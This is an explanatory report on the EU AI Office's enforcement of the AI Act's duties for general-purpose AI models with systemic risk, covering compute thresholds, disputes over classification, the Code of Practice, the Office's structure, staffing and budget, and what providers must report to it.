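# The EU AI Office and its enforcement of the rules on general-purpose AI models with systemic risk

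## The models covered and the rules the AI Office enforces

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. The European AI Office enforces the part of the law that sets duties for companies offering general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind ChatGPT, in the EU. The Office belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive. According to the Commission's *Article 3* page, every reference to the "AI Office" in the Act means the Commission.

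Most of the Act deals with AI systems, the finished applications that people and companies use, and its rules get stricter as the use gets more dangerous. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases. High-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants or scores exams, are legal but carry heavy obligations. Lighter transparency rules apply to some other systems, and the rest are largely free of obligations.

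General-purpose models fit badly into that scheme because they have no single intended use whose danger a regulator could rate. Policymakers at first meant the Act to cover only applications. They added the models themselves after the public launch of ChatGPT in 2022, as Euronews journalist Luca Bertuzzi recounts in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*. The resulting Chapter V places duties on the developer of a model, whatever customers later build with the model.

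Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, describes a hybrid arrangement in which national authorities police most AI systems and the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. Each EU country must name a market surveillance authority, which can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines, and a notifying authority, which appoints the bodies that check high-risk systems before sale. Countries had until 2 August 2025 to name these authorities and a single point of contact, but in March 2026 the Commission's list of contact points still covered only eight of the 27 countries.

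In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with a law known as the AI omnibus. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems and took effect on 27 July, according to the summary in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), part of the non-profit Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act. The omnibus also widened the AI Office's tasks. Marcelin reports that the Commission had proposed having the Office supervise AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines, as well as systems whose maker developed the underlying model.

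### Which models count as general-purpose

Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before bringing them to market. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a developer that later places such a model on the market has to comply like any other developer.

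"Significant generality" is hard to check, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the amount of computation in training as a stand-in, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. That amount of computation is typical for a model with one billion parameters (the values set in training) trained on a large amount of data. The Commission chose language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and found no other kind of output that gives so wide a range of abilities.

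The criterion is only indicative. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train falls outside the definition if it can only transcribe speech or only generate music from lyrics. A model below the threshold can, exceptionally, still qualify if it is general and capable enough. The guidelines do not bind companies, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

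The duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a model or has it developed and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, placing on the market includes offering a model through a programming interface, as a download, in the cloud or inside an app. It can also include purely internal use, if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

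### Systemic risk and the compute threshold

The Act adds a second, heavier set of duties for models with "systemic risk". Article 3 defines this as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, which are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many users or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

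The European Commission's *Article 51* page, whose text is current to 27 July 2026, gives two ways a general-purpose AI model can be classified as having systemic risk. The model can have high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

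Developers and regulators can estimate training compute from two numbers:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of words on which a language model trains. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an example from the guidelines that matches the formula, in which training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

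Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is far above the threshold for a general-purpose model but only 63% of the systemic-risk threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same data takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the systemic-risk threshold. With 15 trillion tokens, a model reaches that threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model would also reach it if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

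Training compute also determines when a company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider itself. The European Commission sets the threshold at one third of the compute used to train the original model. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes. A company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data.

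A model that crosses the 10^25 threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its provider can contest this. Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider may argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof. The extra duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold, even if the provider contests the presumption. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. If it rejects them, the duties continue.

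The Commission designates models using the criteria in Annex XIII, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. They include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and the number of users. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This does not by itself mean that the model poses systemic risk, since reach is one of seven criteria. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision.

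Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance if better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute. Under Recital 111, as excerpted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risks. In late July 2026 the threshold was still 10^25.

### Disputes over the classification

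Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that the Act's definitions of high-impact capability and systemic risk do not fit together. Article 51 appears to classify a model on capabilities alone, so read literally, it would cover a frontier model even if near-perfect safeguards kept it from doing any harm. Article 3's definition of systemic risk requires an actual risk that is significant, able to spread and specific to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues conclude that a model has to satisfy both provisions, although the wording of Article 51 does not make this clear.

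The word "specific" is the main source of difficulty. If it refers to kinds of risk, very little qualifies, because older models can also assist with cyberattacks or disinformation. If it refers to the level of risk, assistance with biological weapons counts when the best models help an attacker substantially more than older ones do. A looser reading would cover any risk from the best models' abilities, even if weaker models share those abilities, so it would include fabricated answers and large-scale discrimination. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open rule like this, but think the law supports the reading based on level of risk, partly because the Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity.

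Under that reading, a harm that old and new models cause to the same degree is not systemic, however grave it is. One of their examples is the production of fake nude pictures with image models that are far from the frontier. They also point out that when better models come out, last year's leading model drops out of the definition, although its risks and its users have not changed.

The best reply is that a regulator needs a line that companies can check in advance. Hacker and colleagues agree that lawmakers may confine the heavy duties to some models to spare small firms, provide clarity or concentrate enforcement, but they object that the Act mixes this practical choice into its definition of systemic risk. The procedure can also correct some misclassifications. A frontier developer with a harmless model can contest its classification, and the Commission can designate a weaker model that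 has an equivalent impact. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, lists reach, scalability and scaffolding (software around a model that extends what it can do) as ways in which a model behind the state of the art may pose systemic risk. The omnibus dealt with fake nude pictures separately, through a ban from December 2026 on AI systems that generate them.

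The mismatch probably changes little for the leading laboratories, since their newest models have the most advanced capabilities and are trained with very large amounts of compute. It could matter much more for a model trained with less compute that has very many users. The Commission would then have to defend designating the model for its impact, while the definition of systemic risk still refers to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

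The heavier duties apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, so a specialised biology model that does not count as general-purpose is exempt from them, however dangerous it is. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, examine ESM3, a family of protein-design models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. The family has versions with 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters, and anyone can download the smallest. Qureshi and colleagues compared ESM3's abilities with a seven-step chain from the intention to make a biological weapon to the weapon's release, and judged that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier. They acknowledge that these are qualitative judgements, not laboratory measurements.

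ESM3 works with protein sequences rather than human language, so it fails the language half of the Commission's criterion. Qureshi and colleagues put its training compute at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, above the general-purpose line and below the systemic-risk threshold. They attribute this figure to the smallest version, which is downloadable and was trained on 771 billion tokens. That cannot be right, because the formula above gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens. Reaching the higher figure would have taken some 165 passes through the data. The figure almost certainly belongs to the version with 98 billion parameters. With that correction, the downloadable version, which worries Qureshi and colleagues most, appears to fall even further outside the Commission's criterion, missing it on compute as well as language.

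Still, the Commission could close the gap without new legislation. Its guidelines allow for a model that misses the criterion but is exceptionally general. The preamble to the Act treats models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training as general, and Annex XIII lists "biological sequences" among the input types the Commission should consider. Qureshi and colleagues regard designation on this basis as the easiest short-term remedy, preferably together with a revision of the guidelines, which the Commission can carry out alone. However, the guidelines place models of weather patterns and physical systems out of scope, so the Commission would have to explain why designing proteins is a "wide range of distinct tasks" when simulating the atmosphere is not.

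Researchers also disagree about how much the gap matters. Peppin and colleagues, cited by Qureshi and colleagues, consider today's biological tools unlikely to add to real-world risk, while others expect AI to help weapon-makers significantly. A designation would require the Commission to take a side.

### The duties, the Code of Practice and the timetable

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four basic duties under the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page:

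- It must keep technical documentation of the model up to date, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it to the AI Office on request.
- It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations.
- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of having their works mined for data.
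- It must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Open-source developers are exempt from the two documentation duties and from appointing a representative if they publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information, allow free use, modification and distribution, and do not charge for the model. They must still have the copyright policy and publish the training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

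For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties, which the European Commission summarises in its FAQ. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against theft and misuse.

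Article 55 leaves open how thorough an evaluation has to be and how much risk is acceptable. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in such details. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with contributions from nearly 1,000 stakeholders, and the Commission released it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53 and concern all providers. The chapter on safety and security corresponds to Article 55. It commits signatories to analyse at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories set their own limits for acceptable risk, but must set them in advance and in measurable terms. Hacker and colleagues object that the four risks leave out discrimination and other harms to fundamental rights, and that providers may neglect these in practice.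 The Code also commits signatories to look for such risks, however.

Providers can choose whether to sign the Code, but the duties behind it apply either way. Under Article 53, a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard is available. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Code is weaker than a standard in one respect, because the Act grants a formal presumption of conformity to companies that follow a harmonised standard and has no such wording for companies that follow a code.

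Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and OpenAI have signed the code of practice. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026. The European Commission says the signatories include most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models. In August 2026, Bertuzzi still named Meta as the notable exception among leading Western laboratories.

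The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. During that year, the AI Office promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out all their commitments as acting in good faith. Its enforcement powers, including fines, began on schedule on 2 August 2026, despite the delay to the high-risk rules. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. ESM3 dates from 2024, so if EvolutionaryScale placed it on the EU market then, the company would have until August 2027 to meet the duties, even if the model were designated promptly.

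## The AI Office's place in the Commission, its decision-makers and its staff

The AI Office is a directorate within a Commission department and is not a separate legal entity. The Commission created it through its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), while the Parliament and the member states were still completing the AI Act, so that preparations could start early. Under that decision, the Office belongs to the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT) and works under the department's annual management plan.

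The decision took effect on 21 February 2024, and the Office began work on 16 June. The Commission created the Office by converting DG CNECT's existing Directorate A, according to Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024). Lucilla Sioli, an economist who joined the Commission in 1997, has been the Office's director since it opened.

### The Office's legal identity

The AI Office has no legal personality, unlike EU agencies such as ENISA, the cybersecurity agency, which can sign contracts and appear in court in their own name. A provider that wants to challenge one of the Office's measures therefore has to sue the Commission. According to a footnote in its founding decision, the Office is also not a "European Office" under the EU's Financial Regulation, a category for shared services with their own budget rules, such as the EU's Publications Office.

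The AI Act also treats the Office as part of the Commission. Article 3(47), quoted in SpringLex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission, that of helping to implement, monitor and supervise AI systems, general-purpose models and AI governance. The definition refers to the founding decision, which the Commission can amend without asking the Parliament or the member states. Under Article 64, the Commission must develop the EU's expertise in AI through the Office, and member states must facilitate the Office's tasks.

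Under Article 88, as worded on activeMind.legal's *Article 88* page, the Commission has "exclusive powers" to supervise and enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and "shall entrust" the implementation of these tasks to the AI Office. Because the Act treats the Office and the Commission as the same thing, this literally means that the Commission entrusts tasks to itself. The sentence makes sense only as an instruction about internal organisation, and a loose one, because it applies "without prejudice to the powers of organisation of the Commission". The Commission could probably move the work to another directorate without breaking the law, but it could not hand its powers to national authorities, which may only ask it to use them when their own tasks require it.

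Elsewhere the Act switches between the names "Commission" and "AI Office". The Future of Life Institute notes that Article 88 gives the powers to the Commission, while Article 89 gives the task of monitoring providers to the AI Office. Article 92 likewise has the AI Office evaluate models, yet the Commission's 2026 implementing regulation on evaluations and fines describes that article as empowering the Commission. The choice of name therefore has no legal effect.

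The founding decision gives the Office the job of investigating possible infringements, evaluating models and assisting "in the preparation of decisions of the Commission". Its officials gather the evidence and draft the decisions, but the final decision may be made several levels above them.

### From case team to College

Case teams with mixed expertise investigate possible infringements, according to the European Commission's recruitment notice *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (July 2026). Technology specialists evaluate models and analyse evidence, and legal officers work out whether a provider has broken the law. Operations specialists track correspondence and flag missed deadlines, while paralegals manage the case file.

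A draft decision then passes through these levels:

1. The heads of unit A.2 (regulation and compliance) and unit A.3 (safety), which share the enforcement of the rules on models.
2. The director of the AI Office, Lucilla Sioli.
3. The director-general of DG CNECT. In March 2026 this was Roberto Viola, who has held the post since 2015, according to the encyclopedia entry *Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology*.
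4. The responsible Commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, who is Executive Vice-President for technological sovereignty.
5. The College of Commissioners, the Commission's political leadership, with one member from each of the 27 EU countries.

The Commission's Legal Service also reviews draft legal acts before their adoption. Many decisions never reach the top of this chain, however.

The AI Act does not specify who in the Commission may sign which decisions. That depends on the EU treaties, the Commission's rules of procedure and the case law of the Court of Justice. The College of Commissioners decides collectively, by a majority of its members. It can authorise a single Commissioner to adopt management or administrative measures in its name, and it can delegate such measures to directors-general. It must take decisions of principle itself.

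The Court made this distinction in two competition cases. In *AKZO Chemie* (1986), it accepted that the Commissioner for competition could act alone in ordering an inspection of a company, because an inspection is only a step in gathering evidence. In *Commission v BASF* (1994), which concerned a cartel of plastics producers, it held that only the College can adopt a decision that finds an infringement and imposes a fine. The College must adopt the reasoning as well as the outcome, and officials may correct only spelling and grammar after the vote.

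If the same distinction applies to the AI Act, the College can delegate requests for information and demands for access to a model to Virkkunen or a senior official, because such requests and demands are ways of gathering evidence. The College must decide on fines itself. Article 101 gives the power to fine to the Commission, as the European Commission's *Article 101* page confirms, and a fine under the AI Act closely resembles one in a cartel case. The College very probably must also decide on any order to withdraw a model from the market, given how seriously it would affect the provider.

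It is less clear whether the College could delegate two other kinds of decision. Opening formal proceedings does not settle whether a provider broke the rules, so the College could plausibly delegate that decision, although the College might want to discuss a case against a large American company first. Designating a model as posing systemic risk might be reserved for the College because it imposes lasting duties on the provider, but it could also be delegated because the Act already sets the criteria.

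The AI Office's founding decision ends with the words "For the Commission" and the name of Thierry Breton, then the Commissioner for the internal market. This signature does not show who took the decision, because decisions adopted by the full College can also carry a single Commissioner's name.

### The units that enforce and the units that promote

The Office has six units and two advisers, one for science and one for international affairs, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page. Two of the units enforce the AI Act, and the other four mostly fund AI or encourage its use.

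Unit A.2, "AI Regulation and Compliance", has many duties besides taking enforcement action against providers. A vacancy notice from the European Commission (2025) describes its work on guidelines, secondary legislation and technical standards, and its coordination with national authorities. The unit also acts as secretariat to the AI Board, where the member states are represented, runs a help desk for companies, and manages staff and finances for the whole Office. The advertised post was for a team leader on high-risk systems and product safety, which have little to do with general-purpose models.

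Unit A.3, "AI Safety", concentrates on the most advanced models. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that most of its staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Early recruits included Jan Brauner from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

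The safety unit had no permanent head for its first 18 months. In December 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the Commission had filled the post, vacant since June 2024. Delescluse had two decades of experience in digital policy. The post was vacant the whole time experts were drafting the Code of Practice and for the first months in which the duties on models applied.

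EUbusiness describes the work of three of the promoting units:

- "Excellence in AI and Robotics" funds research and development and coordinates GenAI4EU, a programme to bring generative AI into European industry.
- "AI Innovation and Policy Coordination" carries out the EU's AI strategy and supports AI Factories, which give companies and researchers access to supercomputers. It also supports regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision.
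- "AI for Societal Good" runs international projects on subjects such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis.

The fourth, for AI in health and life sciences, is the newest. The Office still had five units in May 2025, shortly before a wider reorganisation of DG CNECT took effect on 1 July. *EU Commission remaps digital department to bolster platform, cyber, AI teams* (Bertuzzi, 2025) described the reorganisation as an attempt to strengthen the teams working on platforms, AI and cybersecurity.

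This mixture goes back to the founding decision, which requires the Office both to enforce the AI Act and to support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use of trustworthy AI". On the European Commission's *Communications Networks, Content and Technology* page, DG CNECT likewise undertakes to enforce the EU's rules on AI and to make Europe a leading continent in AI innovation. Critics question whether one organisation can do both well.

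### The tasks the omnibus added

The AI omnibus, published on 24 July 2026 as the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), made the Office responsible for many AI applications as well as models. The Office's founding decision had already given it the task of monitoring systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. The omnibus gave it exclusive competence over these systems, so national authorities no longer supervise them, with certain exceptions.

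An AI application can come under the Office's supervision in two ways. One is that the same company or corporate group develops both the application and the general-purpose model it is built on, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains. The other is that the application is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission designates these services under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, and each has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

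ChatGPT meets both conditions because OpenAI makes the application and the models behind it, and the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). If an unrelated start-up builds a tutoring program on an OpenAI model, a national authority supervises the program and the AI Office supervises only the model. The AI Office supervises xAI's chatbot, Grok, when people use it inside the social network X, because X is a designated platform.

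National authorities still supervise some AI systems even when the same company made both the system and its underlying model. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery and medical devices, and AI that courts, police, border authorities and financial institutions use. CADE adds certain other high-risk uses. These exceptions spare the Office some of the most specialised work, which would have required it to know how hospitals or banks operate.

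The Office still has considerable work to do. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* records that the new competence applied from 2 August 2026. The power to enforce the rules on models began the same day. For systems within its remit, the Office now has to enforce the bans on dangerous practices and the transparency rules, which require chatbots to identify themselves as machines and deepfakes to carry labels. The postponed duties for high-risk systems follow in December 2027.

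Reports and complaints also add to the Office's work. Providers of these systems must send it reports of serious incidents, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three new reporting channels. Anyone can complain about an AI system that the Office supervises, people who work with providers can report violations in confidence, and companies that build on a general-purpose model can report its developer. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, but their chatbots have very many users who might complain. Somebody has to sort these complaints, and many will concern matters unrelated to systemic risk, such as missing labels.

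The omnibus also requires the Commission to give the Office adequate human, financial and technical resources for its tasks, according to a summary by the European Parliament. The summary does not include a staffing figure.

### How many people work there

Published staff figures range from 30 to more than 140, mainly because they count different groups at different times. In *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024), Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, distinguished between the whole Office and the people implementing the law. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, July 2026) counted only the unit that evaluates models. A few days later, Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gave a combined figure for the two enforcing units. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*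 (McNeil, 2026), an Associated Press report, mentioned only the people who were joining.

| Date | Number | Who it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about 85 | the whole Office | Voss |
| December 2024 | about 30 | staff implementing the AI Act | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | more than 125 | the whole Office | Transformer |
| Mid-2026 | more than 140 | the whole Office | Pisonero Hernández |
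| Mid-2026 | more than 40 | the safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| Late July 2026 | 36 | the safety unit | Stan |
| Late July 2026 | 71 | the safety and compliance units | Politis |
| 31 July 2026 | 38 | "additional" staff | McNeil |
| September 2026 | about 40 | the safety unit | New York Times, cited by Uuk |
| During 2027 | about 40 | new posts in the two units | European Commission |

Most of these figures are consistent. In summer 2026, about half of the Office's staff worked in the two enforcing units, and if the safety unit had 36 people, the compliance unit had 35. In May 2026, the Commission's page still gave the older total of more than 125. The safety unit's July figure of 36 is slightly below the one Virkkunen had given earlier, possibly because people had left or because trainees and experts on loan from national governments were counted differently.

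McNeil describes 38 additional people as a team that would begin monitoring AI companies when enforcement started. They are probably planned recruits, because their number is very close to the 40 or so posts that the Commission was advertising at the time. Those posts open only during 2027, so if the 38 are the people due to fill them, they were not in Brussels when the powers took effect.

The Office has also grown more slowly than the Commission planned. In May 2024, the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported that the Office would have more than 140 staff when it opened that June. Six months after opening, it had about 85, and it passed 140 roughly two years late. A later plan to add 35 people to its staff of 125 by the end of 2025 would have brought it to about 160.

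Outside recommendations are higher still. Voss wanted more than 200 people in the compliance and safety units alone by the end of 2025. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 for the supervision of general-purpose models by 2030. If the Commission fills all 40 new posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people at the end of 2027, about 49 short of Pour Demain's minimum and about 89 short of Voss's.

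The shortfall against Pour Demain's figure is larger than the difference between the two totals, because all 160 of its people would supervise general-purpose models. Many of the 71 do other work, such as drafting guidelines on high-risk systems or running meetings of the AI Board. Christoph, writing before the omnibus became law, warned that the new responsibilities for applications would add to the shortage. Neither recommendation is a precise measure of need, since nobody yet knows how many cases the Office will open or how hard providers will fight them. Voss based his figure partly on the team enforcing the Digital Services Act, which Virkkunen had promised to bring to 200 people by the end of 2025.

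The UK's AI Security Institute is the most common comparison. It had about 250 staff in August 2025, around 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. The whole AI Office had about half as many people at the time. The Institute has no AI law to enforce, so it can put most of its effort into studying and testing advanced models. The AI Office also needs lawyers and case managers, and assigns some of its staff to funding programmes. It can hire outside evaluators for some of the technical work. Still, the comparison suggests that the EU has fewer people who can examine a frontier model than the UK does, although only the EU can compel access.

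### Budget, pay and recruitment

The Commission set up the Office without new money. Under the founding decision, its permanent officials came from existing DG CNECT staff. The Digital Europe Programme, the EU's fund for building up digital technology, paid for its other staff and its operations. The money for operations comes from the programme's AI budget, which also funds projects to develop and spread AI.

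From the start, Denmark, Finland and Sweden asked how the Commission would redistribute the money and questioned whether the Office would have adequate staff, as Euronews (2024) reported. The Commission replied that it did not expect additional funds in the EU's long-term budget for 2021–2027. It estimated at the time that the Office would need about 100 people, 20 from within the Commission and 80 from outside it.

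Transformer cites an estimate by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, of €46.5 million for the AI Office, less than half the £100 million for the UK institute at its launch. The EU advertised the 2027 posts before it had agreed the money for them. In the recruitment notice, the Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop hiring, depending on the 2027 budget and the long-term budget for 2028–2034.

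Pay is an obstacle to hiring, especially for technical staff. Transformer found salaries between $55,000 and $120,000 in the Office's job postings. EU staff pay a tax to the EU instead of national income tax, so these salaries are worth more than they appear. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that they would be good in almost any other sector. But technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year, and the Commission's fixed pay scales leave it little room to compete.

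The scales also limit how much experience counts. The 2025 vacancy notice for a team leader required at least five years of legal experience, most of it in a leading or coordinating role. Yet an outsider on a temporary contract would normally start at AD5, the lowest grade for university graduates, unless a recent recruitment competition had set another grade. The Commission could offer AD6 or AD7 based on the candidate's experience and the labour market, and AD8 only in very exceptional circumstances.

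Only EU citizens can apply, which excludes most staff at the American laboratories and many at the UK institute. The UK institute advertises that it can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that Europe has few AI specialists, and that many of them move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said there was an implicit political wish for a mix of nationalities among the staff, but he doubted that any formal rule required it.

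Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says that hiring takes months and that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The procedure for the 2027 posts suggests why. Applicants had until 8 September 2026 to express interest and had to register in a separate EU database. The Commission keeps their details until a post becomes free. It may then invite the best matches to an interview or to multiple-choice tests, though passing the tests does not guarantee a job.

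The Commission nevertheless hired 27 technology specialists in two recruitment rounds in 2024, and the safety unit's early recruits came from the kind of organisations it most needs to recruit from. Keeping them may be harder. Transformer reports that at least two people left the Office for the UK institute in 2025. Many contracts are also time-limited. The new contract agents start with one year and can stay for at most six, while the team leader's temporary contract could last at most five. An investigation of a large provider, followed by an appeal to the EU courts, could outlast the contracts of the people who began it.

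## What providers must report and how supervision by dialogue works

Most of what the AI Office knows about advanced models comes from the companies that make them. Providers must notify the Office of each model with systemic risk and report serious incidents. Those that signed the Code of Practice also submit their risk assessments. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers submit all these documents through EU SEND, a secure online platform. The Office then discusses problems with providers informally and uses its formal powers only when that is not enough.

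### Notification and the list of models

The two-week period for notifying the Commission often begins before training, because it can start when the provider learns that a model will cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) expects companies to estimate the total compute before the main training run, because they allocate computing power well in advance. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold should keep checking its compute use during training and after release, because the Commission treats the provider's later work on a model as part of the same model.

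The notification can be short. The provider gives the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how it calculated the estimate. A provider that contests the classification should add evidence of the model's capabilities, including benchmark results or, for an unfinished model, forecast results. The Commission must give the provider a chance to respond to a draft decision before rejecting its arguments.

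The number of notifications could grow quickly. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update the threshold or make it easier to contest. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the threshold as under review.

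Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. By early December 2026, 16 months after the duties took effect, the Commission did not appear to have published one. The article sets no deadline for the first list. Trade secrecy could justify leaving out a model still in training, but hardly one already on sale. Without the list, companies choosing a model cannot check whether the heavier duties apply to it, and researchers cannot tell whether a provider has failed to notify the Commission of a model.

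### Safety frameworks and model reports

Signatories of the Code promise to send the Office a risk report before each release, which the Act itself does not require. They prepare a safety framework for the whole company and a report on each model, although one report can cover several closely related models.

The framework describes how the company manages systemic risk. It sets out levels of risk, the safeguards the company would need at each level, and when the company will run quick tests during a model's development. It also includes the company's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its existing models have reached. The company must approve the framework within four weeks of giving notice of a model and at least two weeks before releasing it. It then has five business days to give the Office an unredacted copy. After the model's release, the company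 must review the framework at least once a year.

In the model report, the company explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that conclusion. It includes all relevant evaluation results, with at least five random examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so that the Office does not have to rely on scores alone. The company also attaches any available reports from outside evaluators and outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. It may redact the report only where national security law requires it.

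The company sends the Office the report by the day of release, but does not need the Office's approval to release the model. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late. In that case the company first sends an interim version, which must justify going ahead but can leave out the full evaluation results. The public could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the Office sees those results.

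Companies must update the report when something materially weakens their case that the risks are acceptable, such as a serious incident or a gain in capability. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the company must update the report before releasing the changed version. Each of a company's most capable models also needs a new report at least every six months unless, for example, the model has not changed or the company will release a more capable one within a month.

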